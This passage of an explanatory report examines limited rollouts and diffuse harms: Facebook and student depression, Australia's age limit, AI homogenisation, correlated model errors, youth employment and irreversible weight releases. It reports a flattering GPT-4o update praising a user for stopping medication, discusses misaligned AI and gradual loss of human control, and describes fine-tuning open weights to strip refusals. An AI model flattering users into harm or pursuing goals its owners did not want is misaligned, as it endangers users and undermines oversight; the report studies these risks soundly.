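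Splitting that total into b and c is much harder because Braghieri and colleagues did not know which students had accounts. They calculate that if only the non-users had suffered, each would have lost about 0.57 standard deviations, which they consider implausible. They also compare their result for severe depression, 0.07, with the midterm trial's result for feeling depressed, 0.09. The trial could detect only the effects of a person's own use, so the similarity suggests that own use caused most of the harm and c was small.

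The larger trial supports the opposite conclusion. Leaving Facebook in 2020 reduced depression by only 0.039. After adjustment for the 85% of students with accounts, the college effect on depression is about 0.08, so subtracting 0.039 would leave roughly half of it attributable to other people's use. Neither subtraction is very reliable, because the trials involved adults using a very different Facebook more than a decade later, and the margins of error are nearly as large as the effects. The evidence is consistent with either no effect on non-users or a fairly important one.

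With the invented app, people benefited from their own use and were harmed only by other people's. In these studies, people's own use also slightly worsened their measured mood, which is more troubling for a developer. An ordinary A/B test could have detected part of the harm if Facebook had asked enough users how they felt. To detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, the test would have needed roughly 4,400 people in each group.

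### Seventeen years to find the evidence

The health survey's questions stayed the same until the spring of 2008, so all the data Braghieri and colleagues used existed by then. They released the first version of their paper in August 2021, more than 17 years after Facebook opened at Harvard. By that year, 4.3 billion people had a social media account.

Facebook's usage figures looked strong throughout. In September 2005 the site had on average 86 users for every 100 undergraduates at the first 100 colleges it opened to. By early 2006 nearly three-quarters of users logged in at least once a day, and the average user logged in six times a day. A developer watching for crashes, complaints or falling use would have seen no reason to stop.

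The evidence of harm exists because the American College Health Association was already surveying students for other purposes. Its survey asked the same questions before and after Facebook arrived, and included students who hadn't joined. It didn't ask about social media, but researchers could add Facebook's arrival dates afterwards. A survey of Facebook users would have started too late to show how students felt beforehand, and would have left out non-users.

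Even a more careful company might not have found it easy to stop in 2005. The estimate is only about 2.6 times its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. With half the data, the same effect would have been about 1.8 times its standard error, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone who checked halfway through the rollout would probably have found a worrying but inconclusive result.

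Comparing communities also uses data inefficiently. The main analysis included about 360,000 responses, but students at one college share the same teachers, weather and exam timetable, and the method discards all the permanent differences between colleges. As a result, the margin of error is about the same as in a simple experiment that randomly assigned 3,700 individuals. However, such an experiment could not have included c.

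The old rollout also cannot settle arguments about today's platforms. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a critical discussion of the study, points out that the site had no content feed or general photo sharing in those years. It also had less than a hundredth of the users it later gained. Braghieri and colleagues give the same caveat about later features. They add that their results do not show that social media is harmful overall, since they did not measure benefits such as easier contact with distant friends and family.

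### Users who would rather a platform did not exist

Researchers can also estimate the whole sum by asking users. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram, in which participants' answers could affect what they were paid. The usual approach is to ask how much a person would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off.

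The researchers then accounted for effects on people who do not use a platform. The 2023 version of their paper gives social exclusion as an example, since a student without TikTok or Instagram may miss what everyone else is talking about. With those effects included, both platforms made students worse off. Many active users would have preferred a world without the platform they used.

In the example of the invented app, a sensible person could hold both views. If she leaves alone, she goes from −0.3 to −0.5, so she would want payment. If everyone leaves together, she goes from −0.3 to 0, so she would be willing to pay. Bursztyn and colleagues call such cases product market traps. Competition doesn't necessarily help, because a user who moves alone to a healthier rival app still loses touch with her friends.

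This is the most direct evidence that c can be negative and large enough to reverse the overall assessment of a product. But it concerns what students wanted, and people can be wrong about what would make them happy. Participants in the midterm trial valued Facebook less after a month without it, so their earlier answers were unreliable. Students may likewise overestimate how much better a campus without TikTok would be, or overlook whatever would replace it. College students are also unusual because so much of their social life is with people who use the same few apps.

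### The dispute over adolescents

Depression among young Americans rose while social media spread. The number of people aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year went up by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge have argued that social media is a major cause. Other psychologists think the evidence is too weak to support that claim.

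Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed large surveys of adolescents and found only a very small negative correlation between wellbeing and the use of digital technology, so a parent could infer very little about a teenager's happiness from the hours the teenager spent online. They also showed that researchers could reach different conclusions from the same survey by analysing it in different but equally defensible ways.

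Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, criticised Haidt's case in *Nature* in 2024. She argued that most of the data were correlational and that researchers who had looked for large effects had found small or mixed ones. She also worried that a focus on phones could distract from other causes of distress. Finally, she argued that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more, or differently. It is similarly hard to separate cause from effect with heavy chatbot use and psychosis.

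Haidt replies in part that social media affects whole groups. Once most of a school's social life has moved online, a teenager who stays off social media cannot have the social life her parents had at her age, because her friends are now online. Comparing her with classmates who use it will therefore not show what the group has lost.

The model supports the logic of this reply by showing that a weak correlation among individuals cannot rule out a substantial harm to everyone. Suppose half the pupils in a country use the invented app. A survey would find a correlation of about +0.1 between use and wellbeing, which would suggest that the app was slightly good for them. Use would account for only 1% of the variation in wellbeing between pupils. Yet the average pupil would be 0.15 standard deviations worse off than if the app had never existed.

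But it cannot support one either, because if the data cannot reveal c, a critic can propose any value for it, and so can a defender of social media who thinks c is positive. The argument needs evidence from places that received social media at different times, and the college study is the best available. It found harm, but a total effect of 0.085 is much closer to what the sceptics expect than to a catastrophe.

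Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. They had to assume that students' use of Facebook and its effects stayed the same for 15 years and that the harm did not accumulate. But the platform changed enormously, and their results suggest that the harm may have accumulated, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

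The larger deactivation trial weakens any argument that relies on correlations. Allcott and colleagues applied the standard non-experimental methods to their own participants and compared the results with the experimental estimates. The non-experimental estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. If the same is true of surveys of teenagers, the size of a correlation, whether small or large, is poor evidence of the size of the effect.

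Age is an even bigger gap. The larger trial admitted only adults, and the college study and the study of product traps involved college students. Small average harms to young adults, with possibly larger ones for young women on Instagram, make it reasonable to worry about 13-year-olds. But they do not establish how much joining harms a 13-year-old, let alone how much she is harmed by her classmates joining.

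### Australia's age limit

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Some of the law's supporters were thinking about group effects. Dany Elachi, a father in Sydney who campaigned for it, wanted "to change the social norm around social media use", as quoted in Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026). If the law took most children off social media at once, the change in their wellbeing would show roughly the total effect of removing social media from adolescents' lives, including the effect of each person's use on others.

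It has not yet done so. The platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, but many children kept theirs or opened new ones. The table shows what the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, found after three months.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children under 16 who used social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
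| Children who used messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Among children whose accounts survived, roughly one in two reported that no platform had checked how old they were. A separate study in *The BMJ* followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, mostly through their own accounts, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*.

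These results measure compliance, not mental health, so they are not evidence that social media is harmless. Suppose that taking every child off social media would raise average wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, the simple model's figure for early Facebook. The share of children using it fell by only 4.4 percentage points, so the expected improvement is 0.0044 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 800,000 children in each of two groups, and the regulator is following about 4,000 families.

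Even if the limit takes hold, researchers will have trouble interpreting what follows. The law applied to all of Australia on the same day, which leaves no region for comparison like the colleges that were still waiting for Facebook. The move to messaging apps also means children would be replacing one kind of online social life with another. The tougher enforcement rules Parliament passed in September 2026 may make the change larger but will also make it more gradual.

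ETV Bharat's *Delaying Children's First Use Of Social Media May Protect Their Mental Health* (2026) describes a baseline survey of 365 Australians aged 10 to 15, conducted in the six weeks before the country's social media ban took effect. Those who had started using social media at a younger age reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. This does not show that a delay protects children, because anxious children may start earlier, or the parents who allow an early start may differ in other ways. Only a quarter of the children intended to stop using social media after the ban. The researchers plan to question them again over the following year and say it is too early to judge the policy.

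### What the juries decided

American courts reached conclusions before researchers did. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M., who blamed their platforms for her depression and anxiety. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

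The day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury also imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding that the company had put profits ahead of users' safety and made its platforms harmful to children's mental health (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). A separate New Mexico penalty of $25 billion, in October, followed a jury's finding that Meta had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026).

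Most of the other cases have ended in settlements. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory, and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. By early November, Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube had all settled with the two teenagers whose claims were due to be tried next in Los Angeles. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*. The size of a settlement does not measure harm, because it reflects the cost and risk of a trial.

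The Los Angeles verdict is a finding about one person. As this was a civil case, the jury had to decide only whether it was more likely than not that the companies had acted carelessly and that this had contributed to her injuries. Studies of social media, by contrast, usually measure average effects. Suppose a platform makes 1% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and the other 99% better off by 0.01 standard deviations. The average effect is almost zero, so even a perfect experiment measuring that average would show almost no harm. But if the platform had 100 million users, a million of them would have been badly hurt, and a jury that found for one of them could be right.

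If a platform causes an average harm of 0.06 standard deviations, spread thinly over a whole population, there may be nobody who can prove that it caused their depression. Jurors can consider evidence that no deactivation experiment measures, such as what a company's staff knew and which warnings they ignored. Settlements keep some of that evidence out of public view. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) lists avoiding the release of internal documents and testimony by executives among the benefits of settling for the companies.

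Personal injury law is also better suited to harm from a person's own use than to harm from other people's use. A woman who used Instagram for ten years can ask a jury to examine her own history with it, but a girl who never had an account, and became lonely because her friends did, would have a hard time showing that Instagram owed her anything. School districts come closer to suing over effects on a whole community, and they account for an estimated 2,000 of the roughly 9,800 pending cases. The first district selected for trial settled with all the companies, so its claim never reached a jury.

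## Diffuse effects of AI on work, culture and institutions

A diffuse harm affects a great many people, often including people who never used the product, but it affects most of them so slightly that they would not think of suing. It also leaves no incident to report.

Suppose an AI tool makes it so easy to write plausible emails that 500 million people each spend ten extra seconds a day deleting them. Together they lose about 1.4 million hours a day, but each person loses too little time to complain. If the developer first gives the tool to 10,000 people, it will find that they write emails faster but learn nothing about the effect on the people who receive them.

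Researchers have measured some effects of this kind in AI. Others, including the most serious, are so far only arguments.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated the stories written with these ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories also resembled each other more than the unaided ones did, an effect called homogenisation. Doshi and Hauser compare this result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model while writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

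A limited rollout would have recorded better stories and probably happier writers. It would have missed the stories growing more alike, because developers usually score each answer separately, and similarity shows up only when stories are compared with each other.

Later research has mostly found the same. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human-written essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar pattern among 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The feedback improved their play, but their opening moves became more alike.

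*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for thinking about rollouts. The researchers collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people working alone, people editing a model's draft, and people who had the model finish their own draft. They also collected the model's unedited answers to represent users who copy them.

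One task was to explain why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People's explanations included aliens draining the stars' energy, a huge passing cloud, and the world being an illusion whose artist was erasing it. The model's explanations included a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

Copying the model's answers raised average quality the most and reduced variety the most. When people and the model shared the work, the answers were more varied than the model's own but less varied than those of people working alone.

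### Why a small release hides the narrowing

Nguyen and colleagues measure variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen pieces of work. If a share x of writers use the AI, both pieces come from unaided writers with probability (1 − x)², both come from AI users with probability x², and otherwise there is one of each. Variety is therefore

(1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

where H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, A is the difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and M is the difference between one of each. Average quality is simpler, because it rises in a straight line as more people use the AI.

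The table uses invented values of 0.60 for H, 0.40 for A and 0.62 for M. M is slightly higher than H because AI-assisted stories can closely resemble each other and still differ from what people write alone.

| Share of writers using AI | Average quality | Average difference between two stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0.600 |
| 1% | 50.1 | 0.600 |
| 10% | 51 | 0.602 |
| 50% | 55 | 0.560 |
| 100% | 60 | 0.400 |

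At 10% adoption, variety is slightly higher than before, because AI-assisted stories are still unusual. At 50%, half of the eventual gain in quality has appeared, but only a fifth of the eventual loss of variety. Someone tracking the whole collection of stories as access widened would therefore get little warning of this loss.

However, a developer could get a warning from a small test by comparing the testers' stories with each other. This estimates A, which is also the variety at full adoption. Nguyen and colleagues needed only 50 pieces per task for each way of working. Homogenisation is therefore easier to detect than most diffuse effects, if someone looks for it.

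The estimate would still assume that people write the same way no matter how many others use the AI. If unaided writers pick up habits from the AI-assisted stories they read, H will fall too, and a small test cannot show this. The experiment also gave everyone the same tasks. People outside a study choose their own subjects, which should keep their work more varied.

Developers can reduce the effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that more variety remained when people could work through ideas with the AI in smaller steps and when the AI used a mix of models and personas.

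Evidence that AI makes creative work more similar is mixed. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that creators who adopted the image generator Stable Diffusion contributed new ideas faster than those who did not. The people contributing new ideas also became more diverse once open-source image tools appeared. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes only that people working with AI tend to produce more similar work "in some settings".

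These studies measure similarity, and calling it a harm requires a further argument, which is fairly strong for science but weaker for fiction. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) cites research suggesting that, on hard problems, the diversity of a group can matter more than the ability of its members. If a thousand astronomers all investigate dark matter as the cause of an observation, they will take a long time to discover that the cause is actually a cloud. In fiction, someone who reads ten stories a year may prefer ten better ones and never notice that stories in general have become more alike.

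### When everyone makes the same mistake

Similar outputs matter more when organisations use them to make decisions. Suppose ten banks use AI to screen loan applications, and each rejects 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. A rejected applicant can try the next bank, so the damage depends on whether the banks reject the same people.

If the banks' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. If they all use the same model and feed it the same information, the chance is 10%. The middle row of the table assumes that 5% of good applicants have some feature that every bank's model misreads, and that the banks' remaining errors are independent.

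| Banks' errors | Each bank's error rate | Chance that all ten reject a good applicant | Good applicants shut out, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | almost certainly none |
| About half shared | 10% | 5% | 50,000 |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 100,000 |

A trial at one bank would find the same 10% error rate in every row, and so would a trial at all ten unless someone matched the applicants across banks. Using ten different models helps much less if they share even some blind spots.

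Different language models do seem to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

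Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. However, the tested models are now well out of date, and some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, in which case people might choose them too.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer used a language model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and the simulation did not include human recruiters, who would also reject many of the same people.

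The results changed in a more realistic version, in which each applicant could take only one job and each employer could fill only one. When every employer used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Employers did worst, because a single model's mistakes kept more of the best candidates out of work. So even where researchers can measure the correlation, they cannot say whether it is harmful without deciding whose interests count.

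### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI is reducing the number of jobs for beginners, a company's trial of an AI assistant will show existing staff finishing more work but will not show the lost jobs, because the graduates whom the company would otherwise have hired next year are not in the trial. Each of those graduates could lose a lot, but neither they nor anyone else could tell which of them had missed out on a job because of AI.

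The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

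The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

Economists disagree about what causes the gap. After the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work.

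But their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), also gives several reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks once they account for education, and exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their results descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

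SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. It dates these effects from 2022, but ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year, so any fall in hiring before then probably had another cause.

A comparison between occupations can also exaggerate the damage, because people move between them. Suppose there are 100,000 young people in exposed jobs and 100,000 in other jobs. If 5,000 who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the numbers change to 95,000 and 105,000. The first group appears to have fallen 9.5% behind, although everyone has a job. This is interference again, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP data fell by about 2% while employment in every older age group grew.

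It is hard to isolate AI's effect by comparing firms that adopted it with firms that did not. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and adopters may take customers from other firms, which then hire fewer people too. So after more than three years of general release, with records on millions of workers, economists still cannot say how much of the gap AI caused. They probably could not have learned more from a rollout stage of a few weeks.

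### Gradual disempowerment

Researchers have data on stories, errors and payrolls, even if they disagree about what it means. The claims about institutions below are arguments about the future, and nobody has data that could confirm them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. The argument goes roughly as follows:

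1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that needs workers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more and more work, including making decisions.
3. Organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that do not, so each has a reason to hand over more.
4. As institutions depend on people less, they have less reason to serve them, and voting or choosing what to buy has less influence over them.
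5. The changes reinforce each other. An economy that runs without human workers, for example, can pay for politics and culture that favour it.
6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

AI rollouts could succeed at almost every step without revealing the harms of widespread adoption. Suppose a tax office lets an AI handle appeals, and the AI is faster and more accurate than the staff. The office should keep it by any sensible test, but no single office can test what happens when thousands of offices do the same.

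*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, disputes the economic step in the paper's argument. Even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies, land and computers, and would receive the income from them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it. A few people might end up owning nearly everything, but that would be a concentration of power among humans, which is a different and more familiar danger.

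The notes conclude that everyone could lose control only if the AI were misaligned, pursuing goals its owners did not want, or if competition were implausibly fierce. The author guesses that all humans losing power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that obedient AI does not solve collective action problems. Two countries in an arms race could each have an excellent, obedient AI adviser and still hand their armies over to AI because each fears the other will do so first. The disagreement is partly about whether better advice makes it easier for rivals to reach agreements. Better advice might help if both sides can see the danger clearly, but it might also make each side better at bluffing.

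The same notes raise an objection that matters more for limited rollouts: a gradual problem gives people time to respond. They will understand it much better once it begins, and they will have powerful AI to help. That is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as an emergency. But it assumes that people would recognise the problem while they could still reverse it. The argument over young workers suggests that recognition could take years even for something as easy to count as jobs, and influence is much harder to count.

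### Many small failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many lesser harms from AI weaken society until an ordinary shock brings it down. Most writing on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, focuses instead on one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over.

In her account, different AI products first cause limited damage in particular systems, such as financial markets or the news. The damage spreads through the connections between these systems, and separate problems make each other worse. Meanwhile, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption does more harm than the last. Eventually, an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse.

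Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fabricated images and stories have made it hard to know whom to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and nations that no longer trust each other cannot organise a joint response. Local conflicts grow into wars.

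This is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh assigns no probability to it. She answers two objections. One is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the spread of COVID-19 as an example. That example also counts against her argument, because most economies recovered from the pandemic.

The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is sensible, but such bodies might not recognise a critical threshold before society crossed it, and she leaves open how to identify early warning signals.

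Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for treating people as passive. In each, one change leads to another that makes things worse, with little resistance. In practice, people who feel threatened by a technology form movements, go on strike or vote for someone who promises to stop it, which changes the technology's course. But Jedlička thinks fear of what AI is about to do could itself cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the AI arrives.

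His criticism makes both scenarios less likely to unfold as written, but people have to notice that something is wrong before they can resist it. They notice mass redundancies quickly but may not notice that companies have stopped advertising a certain kind of job, or that every story they read has the same structure.

### Is this ordinary social change?

A sceptic could accept all the measurements and still see nothing in them that should worry a developer. New technology has always changed which jobs exist and what people write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment continued and real wages rose in earlier waves of innovation, though each wave was different. AI also has benefits. The less creative writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment gained most from it, and the world may well be better if stories are slightly less varied but many more people can write a good one.

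It is also unclear who should decide. If a company held back a coding assistant to protect junior programmers, it would be making employment policy for countries whose citizens never elected it. Its customers would lose a useful tool, though a competitor would probably sell them another. Governments have better means of dealing with a fall in hiring, such as taxes and training schemes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar view of gradual loss of control. No single system or event causes it, so managing it would depend largely on how society adopts AI and meets the needs of the people it displaces.

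Most of this objection is right. A release decision is a poor place to settle what kind of economy or culture people should have, and a developer that tried to weigh every distant effect would never release anything. The comparison with earlier technology is a weaker reason not to look for such effects, because societies adapted to those earlier changes partly by finding out what was happening and passing laws in response.

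Developers also have information that nobody else can collect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude to separate jobs in which AI replaces people's work from jobs in which it supports that work. Without these data, they could not have linked the employment gap to the way people use AI, because they would have had only payroll records. Anthropic could not have found the gap in its own data, which do not record whom companies hire.

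## Releases that no later stage can undo

A government that notices a fall in hiring late can still respond. Limited rollouts likewise depend on the developer being able to withdraw a faulty version. Some releases cannot be undone, so the developer has to make the right decision beforehand.

### What a rollback leaves behind

People copy published weights and share altered versions, so deleting the original files has almost no effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that no "wholesale rollback" of the copies is possible. Leaked weights spread the same way. A thief might keep stolen weights private, which would limit the number of users, but the developer might never learn of the theft.

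Information also outlasts the model that supplied it. If a chatbot explains to someone how to make a nerve agent, that person keeps the explanation even if the developer switches the chatbot off the next day. This matters less when someone can make the information useless. A description of a software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the patch, but no comparable fix protects people against a nerve agent.

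A rollback also does not reverse harm that users have already suffered. If someone stopped their medication, received praise for it from the flattering GPT-4o update, and then relapsed, OpenAI's withdrawal of the update did not undo the relapse.

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can shut it down after the first few injuries, but once it has published the weights, it cannot stop other people from running the model, however many injuries follow.

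### The value of waiting

Economists worked out how to reason about such decisions in the 1970s, mainly for environmental problems such as whether to develop a wilderness. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), independently reached a similar result. If a decision is irreversible and better evidence will arrive later, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who is not averse to risk.

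Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and only two periods matter. Publication brings 10 units of benefit per period. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does 60 units of harm per period. The expected gain is therefore 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 units per period.

Publishing now has an expected total of 8 units and never publishing is worth 0, so a developer choosing between these two options will publish. But if the developer will know by the start of the second period whether the model is dangerous, it can wait and publish only if the model is safe. Waiting has a 90% chance of bringing 10 units, or 9 on average.

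| Choice | Period 1 | Period 2 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, learn whether the model is dangerous, then decide | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Release in a reversible form, learn, then continue or withdraw | 4 | 9 | 13 |

A developer that waits gives up 4 units, the expected gain from the first period. The evidence from waiting is worth 5 units, because it lets the developer avoid a 10% chance of losing 50 units in the second period. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it loses the 4 units without any benefit.

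The evidence also has to be good. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but detects a dangerous model only half the time. Waiting for the result is then worth 6.5, so the developer should publish at once. In this example, the test has to catch more than 80% of dangerous models to justify the delay. For a catastrophe that happens once in decades, a few months of limited use would catch far fewer than that, though a good test of the model's abilities might catch enough.

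The last row of the table shows the case for limited rollouts. A developer that can withdraw the model gets both the benefits of the first period and the evidence. But this case depends on withdrawal ending the harm and on the reversible release revealing the dangers of the irreversible one.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI tried to make an irreversible release gradual in 2019. In February, it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

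OpenAI could not take back any of these releases, but each one exposed only a weaker model to misuse while OpenAI and its partners studied what the next might do. When it published the full model, OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey run with researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, so the last step looked small. Other partners had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

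During the nine months, OpenAI learned mostly from experiments that outsiders ran. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence. Propagandists may have found the smaller models too poor to be useful, and any who did use one would not have told OpenAI.

The delay could also limit access only until someone else reproduced the full model. In August 2019 two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, anyone could get the replica while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

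Releasing a model in growing sizes gives useful warning only if the larger model does the same things as the smaller one, somewhat better. The earlier stages will not reveal a dangerous ability that appears only at the largest size. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without getting a copy. It did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025.

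### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that somebody posted the weights online a week later. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them, and within days hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

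This rollout was formally limited to selected users under a non-commercial licence, but a single recipient could turn it into a general release by leaking the weights. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with 1,000. A stage that shares weights is therefore more likely to become irreversible as it adds recipients, yet the developer needs many recipients to learn much from it.

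The outsiders who got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in 2026 had access to a service, not a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out. Meta could not do this after the LLaMA weights leaked. No known catastrophe followed, and many people used the models for ordinary research. That was fortunate, because Meta would have had no way to cut off access if the models had been dangerous. A few months after the leak, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

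### Testing what an attacker could make

Anyone with some skill can further train a model whose weights have been published. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the model as released, but a determined attacker would alter it first.

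Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, a team at the company made altered copies of the larger model. These copies no longer refused harmful requests, and the team trained them to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. The team wanted to estimate what a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars could achieve, assuming the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

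The altered model did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's services. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety rules require stronger precautions. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

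OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what open models could already do. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. OpenAI published both models in August 2025.

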